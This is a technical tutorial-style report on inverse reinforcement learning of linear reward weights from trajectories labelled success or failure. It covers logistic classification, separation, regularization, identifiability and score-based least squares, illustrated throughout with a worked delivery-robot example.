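# Learning linear reward functions from trajectories labelled as success or failure

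## The problem: features, weights and one label per trajectory

A person records several attempts at a task by a robot or a human operator and marks each recording, or trajectory, as a success or a failure. An engineer has already chosen what to measure at every moment of an attempt, such as whether the robot is close to a person. A program, the learner, has to find a weight for each measurement so that the weighted sum, called a linear reward function, works as a score for behaviour. A planning program can then look for behaviour with a high score, including in situations that nobody recorded.

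For many tasks, people can't write the weights down by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Both could drive competently, but they did not believe they could put numbers on these trade-offs with any confidence. They report that in practice engineers tweak the weights until the robot does what they want.

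### From single steps to one vector

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent (the robot or person doing the task) takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average.

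The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as recovering a reward function from expert demonstrations. In practice, this means finding the parameters w that best explain what the expert did. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes IRL from behavioural cloning, in which a program copies the expert's behaviour directly without inferring its goal. Learning a reward is useful in settings such as the factory described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016), where the shapes or sizes of the parts may change. A copied policy may stop working after such a change, while a reward for clean, painted and joined parts still describes the job.

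The rewards in question here are linear. Each feature φₖ(s,a) is a known measurement of a state and action, and the reward is

R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_Kφ_K(s,a).

The features can take any form, however complicated, as long as someone has fixed them beforehand. Only the K weights are unknown, and they are the same in every state. Adding up the reward over a whole trajectory gives

Σₜ R(sₜ,aₜ) = Σₜ w·φ(sₜ,aₜ) = w·Σₜ φ(sₜ,aₜ) = w·Φ(τ),

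where Φ(τ), the feature count, is the sum of each feature over the steps of the attempt. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Φ(τ) is then a discounted sum, and the line goes through unchanged.)

*Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) notes that the same weight vector appears in the reward for a moment and in the score for a trajectory, so estimating one also gives the other. This makes the problem tractable. A success or failure label on a whole trajectory constrains the reward for every step, even though it doesn't show which step went wrong.

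The argument needs features that add up over steps. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) state this as a separate assumption in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*. The number of near-collisions on a trip satisfies it, but the severity of the worst near-collision does not, because it is a maximum over steps rather than a sum.

The feature expectation μ of a policy is its average feature count. Abbeel and Ng show that the policy's expected total reward is w·μ, so two policies with the same μ have the same expected total reward whatever the weights are.

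### Six trips by a delivery robot

This report uses a small invented example throughout. A delivery robot has two features, arrivals at the destination and near-collisions with people. Someone has recorded six trips and labelled each one y = 1 for success or y = 0 for failure.

| Trajectory | Label y | Arrivals | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
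| F1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| F2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

On F1 and F3, the robot reached the destination but frightened people on the way. On F2, it disturbed nobody but made no delivery. The learner has to estimate two weights, w₁ for an arrival and w₂ for a near-collision.

### Why successes alone are not enough

Suppose the learner has only S1, S2 and S3. A large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which gave the first formal statement of IRL, calls this problem degeneracy. The most trivial reward function in the set is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it (Alexander, 2018, *Learning from humans*, The Gradient), so it is always a possible answer.

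Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the ambiguity to three causes. First, a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, and neither does adding the same constant to every state's reward in the endless tasks they study. Watching an optimal agent therefore can't determine the reward's scale or the added constant. Third, the observations may fit two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in another environment. Amin and Singh treat only this third cause as a real gap in knowledge, and they close it by watching the same agent in several environments that the learner picks.

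*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives an everyday example of such a gap. A person shows a robot how to move around a table with a laptop on it. The robot cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether closeness to the laptop was unimportant or whether the person failed to convey how the robot should treat it.

For the delivery robot, the learned reward depends on how the learner interprets "success". If it treats all three successes as the best possible trips from a common starting point, S1 and S2 must earn the same total. Then w₁ = w₁ + w₂, so w₂ = 0, and near-collisions drop out of the reward. This is worse than ambiguity because the answer is definite and presumably wrong. If the learner assumes only that the successes were good enough, it cannot distinguish w₂ = −0.1 from w₂ = −5.

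How much this matters depends on what the learned reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a wrong reward is acceptable for imitation as long as it helps the imitator, but not for finding out what a person actually prefers. Abbeel and Ng aimed only at imitation. They guarantee the performance of the learned policy and state that their method may never recover the true reward.

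We now add the failures and require every success to outscore every failure. S2 must beat F3, so w₁ + w₂ > w₁ + 2w₂, which means w₂ < 0. S2 must also beat F2, so w₁ + w₂ > 0. The other comparisons follow from these two. A near-collision must therefore lower the score, but by less than an arrival raises it. Because the units of reward are arbitrary, only the direction of (w₁, w₂) matters, and the directions that satisfy both constraints make up one eighth of the full circle. The constraints also rule out the all-zero reward, which gives successes and failures the same score.

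Many different weights still fit the labels. For example, (10, −1) and (10, −9) both rank all three successes above all three failures. Under (10, −1), a delivery with two near-collisions earns 8 and staying at the depot earns 0, so a robot choosing between them should make the delivery. Under (10, −9), the same delivery earns −8, so the robot should stay. Both outcomes are labelled "failure", and the labels provide no basis for ranking one failure above another.

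*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes this narrowing in general terms, using the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards consistent with the behaviour. Each demonstrator comes with a declared ceiling on its suboptimality gap, the best achievable reward minus the reward the demonstrator earns. Every ceiling is a constraint, so additional demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it. However, a perfectly flat reward always stays in the set, because every gap is zero under it. A failure label marks an attempt that earned too little, so once there is a success to compare it with, all-zero weights cannot fit, because they give both attempts the same reward.

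*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear rewards, adding failure constraints leaves a strictly smaller set of weights. Its "failures" are pairs of language-model outputs that a reward model puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally, rather than trajectories labelled as failures. The set can also get smaller without losing any direction of w, because all-zero weights satisfy every ordinary constraint in the paper's setup but violate any constraint that requires a positive margin. How much a failure narrows the range of possible directions depends on the particular failure.

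### Why failures are often cheap

Shiarlis and colleagues give two reasons to expect failed demonstrations to be available. First, people learn to drive by trial and error, so failed attempts already exist. Nobody could hand-code a reward for driving, but labelling each attempt as a success or failure is straightforward. Second, failing can be easier than succeeding. If experts are scarce but a safe simulator is available, a non-expert can demonstrate many ways to fail.

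They did this themselves for a telepresence robot that has to approach one person while avoiding another. An expert drove the real robot for 47 trajectories. For safety, the 59 failed trajectories came from a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood next to them. Chatterji and colleagues make a similar point about labels with a robot that folds clothes. It is unclear how to reward each arm movement, but anyone can judge the result by looking at the pile afterwards.

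A staged failure helps only with the features on which it differs from the successes. If someone had staged only collisions for the delivery robot, the data would contain F1 and F3 but not F2, and every trip would include exactly one arrival. The weight w₁ would then cancel out of every comparison, and a reward function that penalized arrival would fit the labels as well as one that rewarded it.

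### Two readings of a label

So far we have taken a label to mean that successes score higher than failures. This is an assumption about how the person chose the label, and there is a competing one.

On one reading, the person is a judge, and the label is a coarse report on the trajectory's total reward. Burchfiel and colleagues describe the expert's role as changing from demonstrator to judge, and compare it to scoring an Olympic performance or reviewing a dish. The judge does not need to be good at the task. Alexander gives the example of a simulated body learning to run. People can easily see whether it is running properly, but almost nobody could specify the control signals that would make it run.

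The source of the trajectories doesn't matter either. In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) accept attempts by any policy, good or bad, including old logs of a system in use, and have an expert score them afterwards. They treat each score as the total reward plus noise. Chatterji and colleagues have only a yes or no for each attempt, and they assume that the probability of a yes is a logistic function of w·Φ(τ).

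On the other reading, which Shiarlis and colleagues adopt, the label marks behaviour as something to imitate or to avoid. They write that successful trajectories may not be optimal, but the agent should clearly try to imitate them. They find failures harder to interpret, because a failed attempt may have been wrong throughout or in only one feature. Their algorithm, IRLF, matches the average feature counts of the successes while moving away from those of the failures.

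Work on live feedback, where a trainer comments while the agent acts, uses a related idea. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes policy shaping, which treats "right" or "wrong" as a direct label on the policy. If the trainer is consistent, the agent can keep the actions marked right and drop the others without converting the labels into a reward.

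The two readings pull the delivery robot in different directions. A method built on imitation works with averages, which are

- successes: (1, 1/3)
- failures: (2/3, 5/3)

A robot that matched the successful trips exactly would always arrive but would have a near-collision on one trip in three, as they did. Under the judge's reading, w₂ is negative, so a planner using the fitted weights would avoid near-collisions wherever it could and do better than the average successful trip.

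Averaging also loses information about individual trajectories. The successes differ from the failures by (1/3, −4/3) on average. Using that difference as the weights gives S2 a total of −1 and F2 a total of 0, which ranks a successful delivery below a robot that never arrived. F2 is the only failure without an arrival, and the other two failures outweigh it in the average.

Which reading fits depends on how the labels were produced. A supervisor who labels last month's logs is judging them. The driver who steered a simulated robot into people was producing examples of what to avoid, so it would be odd to treat those runs as a fair sample. The methods also differ in which reading they use. Classification and regression on scores treat the label as a judgment of the trajectory's reward, while maximum-entropy imitation treats it as an instruction about whom to copy.

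## Fitting the weights by classification

If a label is a judgment of a trajectory's total reward, finding the weights is a classification problem. The inputs are the feature counts Φ(τ), the output is the label, and the goal is to find weights whose score distinguishes successes from failures. Logistic regression is the standard method. It is decades old, and statisticians know a good deal about when it fails.

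### The logistic model

Chatterji and colleagues assume that a trajectory τ is labelled a success with probability σ(w·Φ(τ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at z = 0. A trajectory with a higher total reward is more likely to be labelled a success, but either label is always possible.

Their formula has no separate threshold. A trajectory whose feature counts are all zero therefore has a success probability of exactly 1/2, whatever the weights. F2, the trip on which the delivery robot neither arrived nor disturbed anyone, is such a trajectory, so no choice of w could make the model confident that F2 failed. We therefore add a term b:

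P(y = 1 | τ) = σ(w·Φ(τ) + b).

A trajectory is now more likely than not to succeed when w·Φ(τ) exceeds −b. (In one of Chatterji and colleagues' own examples, each combination of state, action and step has its own feature. Every trajectory of H steps then contains exactly H ones, and adding b/H to each weight does the same job.)

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(w·Φ(τ) + b), so one more unit of feature k multiplies the odds by e^(wₖ). If w₂ = −1, each additional near-collision cuts the odds to 37% of what they were.

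### The loss and its gradient

Let pᵢ be the model's success probability for trajectory i. The model gives the observed label probability pᵢ if yᵢ = 1 and 1 − pᵢ if yᵢ = 0. Multiplying these over all trajectories, taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the cross-entropy loss:

L(w, b) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

The maximum likelihood estimate is the w and b that make L smallest. Since the derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), most factors cancel when we differentiate, which leaves

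∂L/∂w = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) Φ(τᵢ)  and  ∂L/∂b = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ).

Gradient descent repeatedly moves w and b a small step against the gradient of the loss. If the model assigns a success probability of 0.2 to a trajectory that succeeded, that trajectory adds 0.8 times its feature counts to the step in w. A failed trajectory with the same predicted probability subtracts 0.2 times its feature counts. Trajectories that the model already classifies correctly and with confidence contribute almost nothing.

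The loss is convex, meaning that it curves upward or stays straight in every direction. If w moves in any direction u and b moves by an amount c, the second derivative along that line is Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(u·Φ(τᵢ) + c)², a sum of terms that are never negative. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

Fitting the model requires no knowledge of the environment. The full probability of the data also includes the probability that the robot produced each trajectory, which depends on its policy and on how the world responds. But those factors don't contain w or b, so they drop out of the minimization. The learner needs only the feature counts and label for each trajectory, and it never has to plan or simulate. Maximum-entropy imitation takes more computation because it models how the trajectories arose, and that model depends on w. With classification,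 knowledge of the environment is needed only after fitting, when a planner looks for behaviour with a high score. Chatterji and colleagues estimate the environment separately by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state.

### The first two steps on the six trips

Start from w = (0, 0) and b = 0, so that every trip has probability 1/2. With a step size of 1, the first step adds half the feature counts of each success and subtracts half those of each failure:

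w = ½[(3, 1) − (2, 5)] = (0.5, −2).

There are three trips of each kind, so b stays at 0. This step is proportional to (1/3, −4/3), the difference between the average success and the average failure, so the successful S2 again scores below the failed F2. A correct solution needs a negative w₂ and a positive w₁ + w₂, but here w₁ + w₂ is −1.5.

The errors after this first step determine what happens next.

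| Trip | w·Φ + b | Predicted probability of success | Error, y − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and S3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | +0.38 |
| S2 | −1.5 | 0.18 | +0.82 |
| F1 | −5.5 | 0.004 | −0.004 |
| F2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| F3 | −3.5 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

S2 now has the largest error, while F1 and F3, whose five near-collisions dominated the averages, have little effect on the next step. A second step of the same size gives w = (2.04, −1.25) and b = 1.04. The sum w₁ + w₂ is now 0.79, so S2 scores higher than F2 and the ranking is correct. The model still gives F2 a 74% chance of success, so the threshold is wrong, but later steps lower b.

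This is the practical advantage of classification over subtracting averages. Once a failure looks bad enough, it stops affecting the weights.

### When the weights grow without limit

With w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the three successes have w·Φ + b equal to 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the three failures have −1.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Every trip is on the correct side of zero, so the data are separable.

When the data are separable, the loss has no minimum. Multiplying w and b by 10 moves every trip's score further from zero on the correct side, and the loss falls from 2.03 to 0.02. Multiplying by 100 lowers it further, but no finite weights bring it to zero. A program that stops when the loss barely changes will still return weights, but their size depends on when it stopped.

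Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that although the weights keep growing, roughly like log t after t steps, their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest data points. For the six trips, this boundary is given by w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and it lies equally far from S2, F2 and F3. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t.

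Soudry and colleagues prove the theorem for models without b. They warn that treating b as the weight of a constant feature usually gives a slightly different boundary, because b then counts towards the length of the weight vector. For the six trips, both versions give the same answer. Soudry and colleagues also note that the theorem is specific to gradient descent. Other optimizers, such as Adam, can end up with a different direction, so on separable data the learned reward depends partly on the choice of optimizer.

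The maximum-margin rule also determines how failures compare with each other, which the labels leave unspecified. Under (2, −1), a delivery with two near-collisions earns the same reward as no delivery at all, because both are failures at the same distance from the boundary.

### What a penalty does to the direction

The usual way to stop the weights from growing without limit is to add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and λ sets the penalty's strength. The cross-entropy loss can't fall below zero, while the penalty grows with the square of the weights, so very large weights increase the total loss. Chatterji and colleagues use λ = 1. Their penalized loss is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum.

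The penalty also changes the direction of w. The table shows the fit to the six trips at several strengths, with no penalty on b.

| λ | w | b | w·Φ for S2 | w·Φ for F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | close to zero, along (0.5, −2) | near 0 | negative | 0 |
| 1 | (0.57, −0.76) | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (3.09, −1.79) | −0.81 | 1.30 | 0 |
| approaching 0 | unlimited, along (2, −1) | unlimited | positive | 0 |

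At λ = 1, the fitted reward ranks the successful S2 below F2, even though weights exist that rank all six trips correctly. At λ = 0.1, the order is right. A strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, where every predicted probability is close to 1/2, so the solution points the same way as the first gradient step. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result by Rosset and others that the solution approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. Changing λ moves the solution between the difference of means and the maximum-margin separator.

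More data weakens the penalty's effect, because the loss is a sum over trajectories and the penalty is not. Ten copies of the six trips with λ = 1 give the same fit as one copy with λ = 0.1. A value of λ that is harmless with a thousand trajectories can reverse a ranking with six, so it makes sense to choose λ by checking predictions against labels left out of the fit.

Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that on separable data, if either gradient descent or the solutions of the regularized problem converge to a direction, both converge to the same one. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the two paths before the limit and finds that their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. This guarantee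 is loose here because the directions that rank the six trips correctly also span 45 degrees, so one path could rank them correctly while the other does not.

### When a finite estimate exists

Without a penalty, whether a finite estimate exists depends on how the successes and failures lie relative to each other. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, review three cases:

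- **Complete separation.** Some w and b put every trajectory strictly on its correct side. No finite estimate exists.
- **Quasi-complete separation.** Some w and b, not all zero, put no trajectory on the wrong side, but at least one lies exactly on the boundary. No finite estimate exists here either.
- **Overlap.** Every choice of w and b, apart from all zeros, puts at least one trajectory strictly on the wrong side. A finite estimate exists.

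According to *A Picture's Worth a Thousand Words* (2020), Silvapulle gave necessary and sufficient conditions in 1981 in terms of intersecting cones, and Albert and Anderson found a more usable version in 1984. Their version reduces to a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. The solution is a bounded w and b that put no trajectory on the wrong side of the boundary and maximize the total distance from it. If that maximum is positive, the data are separated.

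A single contradictory label often doesn't stop the estimate from diverging. *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (2021) takes a perfectly separated dataset with one variable and adds a success and a failure that share the same value of that variable. The data become quasi-completely separated, and the estimate still diverges.

The same thing happens in the delivery robot example. Suppose someone labels a new trip with counts (0, 0) as a success, which contradicts F2. A separating boundary must then pass through (0, 0), so b = 0. Weights such as (1, −0.6) still put no trip on the wrong side, and they can grow without limit. Suppose instead that the new success has counts (1, 3), which contradicts F1. Then w = (1, 0) with b = −1 puts every trip with an arrival exactly on the boundary and F2 on the failure side, so the weights can again grow without limit.

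With both contradictory successes included, the data overlap, so the maximum likelihood estimate is finite. The first contradictory success forces b = 0, and the second then forces w₁ = −3w₂. Keeping S2 on the correct side requires w₂ ≤ 0, while F3 requires w₂ ≥ 0, so only all-zero weights satisfy all these constraints. The estimate for the eight trips is about w = (2.9, −1.2) with b = 0.

Separation can also happen by chance when there are many features. Candès and Sur describe a result by Cover for labels assigned by coin flip. As the dataset grows, the probability that some boundary separates the labels approaches one if there is more than one feature for every two data points, and zero if there are fewer. With 100 recordings and well over 50 features, a learner will probably fit even random labels perfectly. Candès and Sur extend the result to labels that depend on the features, assuming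 the features are normally distributed. The threshold is then less than one feature for every two data points, and it approaches zero as the features come closer to predicting the label perfectly.

A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right. Wu and colleagues study the case where the labels are noisy but there are enough features to make the training data separable anyway. If gradient descent runs to convergence, its predicted probabilities stay wrong by a constant amount, and its expected logistic loss is unbounded. If it stops at a well-chosen moment, the probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. For a broad class of such problems, early stopping needs polynomially many examples to classify nearly as well as possible, while any method that fits the training labels perfectly needs exponentially many. The stopping time in their proof depends on the true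 weights, which are unknown in practice, so these results show what good tuning can achieve but not how to do it.

### What the labels identify

Suppose first that the labels contain no noise, so that a trip succeeds exactly when w·Φ(τ) + b > 0. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no label. Even unlimited, varied data could therefore determine only the boundary, that is, the direction of w and the size of b relative to w.

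Logistic noise adds information about the scale of the weights. Close to the boundary, similar trips receive different labels, and the distance over which this disagreement fades shows how large the weights are. Wu and colleagues note that the share of wrong classifications doesn't depend on the length of w, so many weight vectors minimize it. They add that the expected logistic loss has its minimum at the true weights, including their scale, as long as the logistic model is correct.

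This scale measures how consistent the labels are, not how strong anyone's preferences are. If two judges made the same trade-off between arrivals and near-collisions, but one labelled more carefully, the careful judge's labels would produce a longer weight vector in the same direction. A planner that maximizes w·Φ would choose the same trajectories with either vector.

The labels can't determine the weight of a feature that never varies in the data, whatever kind of noise is present. If every recorded trip includes exactly one arrival, then w₁ and b appear in every score only as the sum w₁ + b, and the loss is the same however we divide that sum between them. Adding a penalty determines the division, but in a way unrelated to the task. A penalty on w alone sets w₁ to zero, and one that also covers b makes w₁ and b equal. Either value of w₁ would look like a finding about how much arrivals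 are worth. Similarly, if all recordings last equally long, we can't learn from the labels whether longer trips are worse. Two features that always rise and fall in proportion cause the same problem, because the labels determine only their combined effect.

### Unequal numbers of successes and failures

An archive may hold every failure and only a few of the successes, because nobody saves a routine trip. If the selection depended only on the label, this affects b and leaves w alone. Suppose the archive keeps a fraction r₁ of successes and r₀ of failures. Among trips with given feature counts, the odds of success in the archive are the original odds times r₁/r₀. The logarithm of the odds becomes

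w·Φ(τ) + b + log(r₁/r₀),

so the weights are the same as before. The same calculation shows that giving failures extra weight in the loss, a common way to balance the classes, mainly shifts the threshold when the logistic model is correct and data are plentiful.

The argument no longer holds if the selection also depended on what happened during the trip. For example, in the staged failures of Shiarlis and colleagues, the mix of collisions and other mistakes reflects the driver's choices, which can change the weights as well as the threshold.

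Unequal numbers of successes and failures also interfere with early stopping. If the dataset contains each of the robot's three failures twice, the first gradient step from zero becomes (−0.5, −4.5), which gives arrivals a negative weight even though the labels are the same. This happens because starting at b = 0 is equivalent to assuming that half of the trips succeed. If b starts at log(3/6) instead, the model begins with the correct overall success rate, and the first step for w again points along (1, −4), the difference of means.

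Imbalance also makes accidental separation more likely. For labels that are unrelated to the features, Candès and Sur find that the limit is 0.5 features per data point when the classes are equal, but 0.255 when 90% of the labels are the same. In their simulations with 4,000 data points at that imbalance, a finite estimate existed in every trial below 0.24 and in none above 0.28. For a dataset of 1,000 recordings with 900 successes, the limit would therefore be about 255 features rather than 500.

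### Wrong labels

The logistic model allows for a judge who wavers over borderline trips, but not for one who presses the wrong button, which can mislabel a trip far from the boundary. The loss on a mislabelled trip grows in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so a single mistake can change the fit a great deal.

Suppose someone labels F1, the trip with three near-collisions, as a success, and the other five labels are correct. The data are now quasi-completely separated. F2 is the only trip without an arrival, and it failed, so w₁ grows without limit while b falls to match. The weight on near-collisions settles at about −0.8, which eventually becomes negligible relative to w₁. A planner using these weights would accept many near-collisions to complete a delivery. A penalty on the weights would keep w₁ finite, but it wouldn't identify the wrong label.

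One way to allow for slips is to change the model to

P(y = 1 | τ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(w·Φ(τ) + b),

where ε is the probability that someone records the opposite label. The loss on any one trip then can't exceed −log ε, which limits the damage from a single slip. The drawback is that the loss is no longer convex, since a convex function that has an upper limit in every direction must be constant. Gradient descent may then reach different answers from different starting points.

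The formula also assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions. Such slips leave the 50% boundary where it was and only pull the probabilities towards 1/2. A supervisor who often misses near-collisions slips mostly in one direction, labelling failures as successes. This moves the boundary, and an ordinary logistic fit will learn the shifted boundary.

### Probability of success or total reward

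Once the learner has fitted w and b, a planner can maximize either the expected total reward, E[w·Φ(τ)], or the probability of a success label, E[σ(w·Φ(τ) + b)]. If each plan leads to a known trajectory, both objectives rank the plans the same way, because σ is increasing. The rankings can differ when outcomes are uncertain, because σ is nonlinear and its expected value depends on more than the expected total reward.

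If w = (4, −2), b = −1 and the robot is certain to arrive, then w·Φ + b = 3 − 2n, where n is the total number of near-collisions. Near the end of the trip, the robot can go through a corridor, where it will have exactly one more near-collision, or through a lobby, where it has a 45% chance of having no more and a 55% chance of having two more.

| Near-collisions so far | Chance of success through the corridor | Chance of success through the lobby |
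|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 58% |
| 1 | 27% | 36% |

The lobby causes 1.1 near-collisions on average and the corridor causes 1, so the corridor always has the higher expected total reward. But the corridor gives the higher probability of success only if the robot has had no near-collisions so far. After one near-collision, the corridor makes failure likely, and the lobby gives a better chance of success. The action that maximises the probability of success therefore depends on what happened earlier, even when the robot is in the same place with the same options.

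Chatterji and colleagues maximize the probability of success, and they point out that the best policy may therefore be non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history as well as the current state, even when the features add up over steps. Standard planning methods work backwards from the end of the task using the Bellman equation, which computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that among expected utilities, which are averages of an increasing function of the total reward, only linear and exponential ones can satisfy such an equation. The reward collected so far adds the same constant to every option under a linear function and multiplies every option by the same factor under an exponential one, so it doesn't change which option is best, but under the logistic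 function σ it can.

*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) cites Bäuerle and Rieder's matching result about policies. Among continuous increasing functions of the total reward, only linear (plus a constant) and exponential ones guarantee a best policy that doesn't depend on the history. But Lepel and Barakat prove that the planner doesn't need the full history, because the current state, the time and the reward accumulated so far are enough. Chatterji and colleagues plan this way, adding running totals to the state and rounding them to a grid to keep the number of cases manageable.

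Other researchers avoid the problem by maximizing the expected total reward instead, for which policies that ignore the history are sufficient. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) assumes the same kind of logistic labels but uses them only to infer the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with linear features. Its algorithm fits the weights by penalized logistic regression, adds random noise to encourage exploration, and passes the result to a standard planner as the reward.

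Maximizing total reward makes more sense when the label is treated as a rough indication of an underlying reward. It is also less sensitive to errors in the fit, because the planner can ignore b and the length of w. Maximizing the probability of success requires both, and separable data, penalties and unequal sampling distort them. If the weights are very small, σ is nearly a straight line over the relevant range and the two goals almost agree. If they are very large, σ is nearly a step, and maximizing the probability of success means maximizing only the chance of crossing the threshold. Maximizing total reward is the wrong goal when the label itself is what matters, as when a delivery with too many near-collisions is worthless however close it came to succeeding.

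The conflict would disappear if the probability of success were a linear function of the total reward. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) starts with a total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, treats it as the probability of drawing a success label, and shows that maximizing the success rate then also maximizes the expected reward. A learner that assumes this linear relationship can use least squares instead of logistic regression.

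## Fitting the weights to scores, with success and failure as a two-point scale

A judge who can call a trip a success or a failure can often also give it a mark out of ten. If that mark approximates the total reward w·Φ(τ), the learner can estimate w by linear regression, with feature counts as inputs and marks as outputs. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin proposed this in 2013 for dialogue systems, and two papers analysed it in 2016. Burchfiel and colleagues call the method distance-minimization IRL, while El Asri and colleagues call it score-based IRL. A success or failure label is then a mark on a two-point scale.

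### Least squares on feature counts

Let vᵢ be the score of trajectory i, and let M be the matrix whose rows are the feature counts Φ(τᵢ). Least squares picks the weights that minimize Σᵢ(vᵢ − w·Φ(τᵢ))². The solution is

ŵ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀv,

as long as the data include K linearly independent trajectories, one for each feature. Under that condition the weights are finite even on separable data, where the logistic loss has no minimum.

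Suppose the delivery robot's judge has the weights (10, −3) in mind. S1 and S3 then score 10, S2 scores 7, F3 scores 4, F1 scores 1 and F2 scores 0. Regression returns (10, −3) exactly. The scores also show that a delivery with two near-collisions (4) is better than no delivery (0), which the labels left open.

The learner can find the weights from scores without seeing a success. The failures F1 and F3 give w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 4, whose solution is again (10, −3), so the learner can predict that a clean delivery would score 10. It would have learned almost nothing from three failure labels and no success.

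The method therefore accepts demonstrations of any quality. Like classification, it requires no planning until the weights have been fitted. Burchfiel and colleagues add that even then the learner needs only a model of how its own body responds to actions, so the demonstrator may be a person or a different robot.

Giving the robot the score as a reward in the final state can't replace the regression. El Asri and colleagues explain that very different trajectories can end in the same state, so the score has to belong to the whole trajectory.

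With fewer trajectories than features, infinitely many weight vectors fit the scores perfectly. Burchfiel and colleagues then use the LASSO, which minimizes

‖Mw − v‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Unlike a squared penalty, whose pull fades as a weight shrinks, this one pulls just as hard on small weights as on large ones, so it sets many of them to exactly zero. It is a bet that only a few of the features matter.

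### How much value a scoring error can cost

Judges make mistakes, and a coarse scale forces them to round. Burchfiel and colleagues bound the resulting loss using δ, the largest gap between a trajectory's true score and the score the judge gave it, and ε, the largest gap between a given score and the fitted one. If the feature expectations of the truly best policy and the policy that is best under ŵ both lie in the convex hull of the recorded feature counts (the set of all their weighted averages), then planning with ŵ loses at most 2(δ + ε) in true value.

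The proof is short. On each recorded trajectory, the true and fitted scores differ by at most δ + ε. Scores are linear in the counts, so at any weighted average of recorded counts the difference is at most the same weighted average of those gaps, which is again at most δ + ε. Write w* for the true weights, μ* for the feature expectation of the truly best policy, and μ̂ for that of the policy that is best under ŵ. Then

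w*·μ* ≤ ŵ·μ* + (δ + ε) ≤ ŵ·μ̂ + (δ + ε) ≤ w*·μ̂ + 2(δ + ε).

The middle step holds because μ̂ is the best choice under ŵ.

After fitting, the learner can check whether μ̂ lies in the hull, but not whether μ* does, because μ* depends on the unknown true weights. If every recording is poor, the best behaviour probably lies outside the hull. For the robot that learned from F1 and F3 alone, the counts of a clean delivery, (1, 0), equal three times those of F3 minus twice those of F1, so errors in the two scores can grow fivefold. If the judge gives F3 half a point too little and F1 half a point too much, the fitted weights become (7.5, −2), and the predicted score for a clean delivery is off by 2.5 points. The learner can still use poor demonstrations, but it needs more accurate scores for them.

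If a coarse scale divides a score range R into equal bins and replaces each score by the centre of its bin, the rounding error δ is at most half a bin's width. Before any regression error is added, the bound 2δ is therefore R/5 for five bins and R/2 for two.

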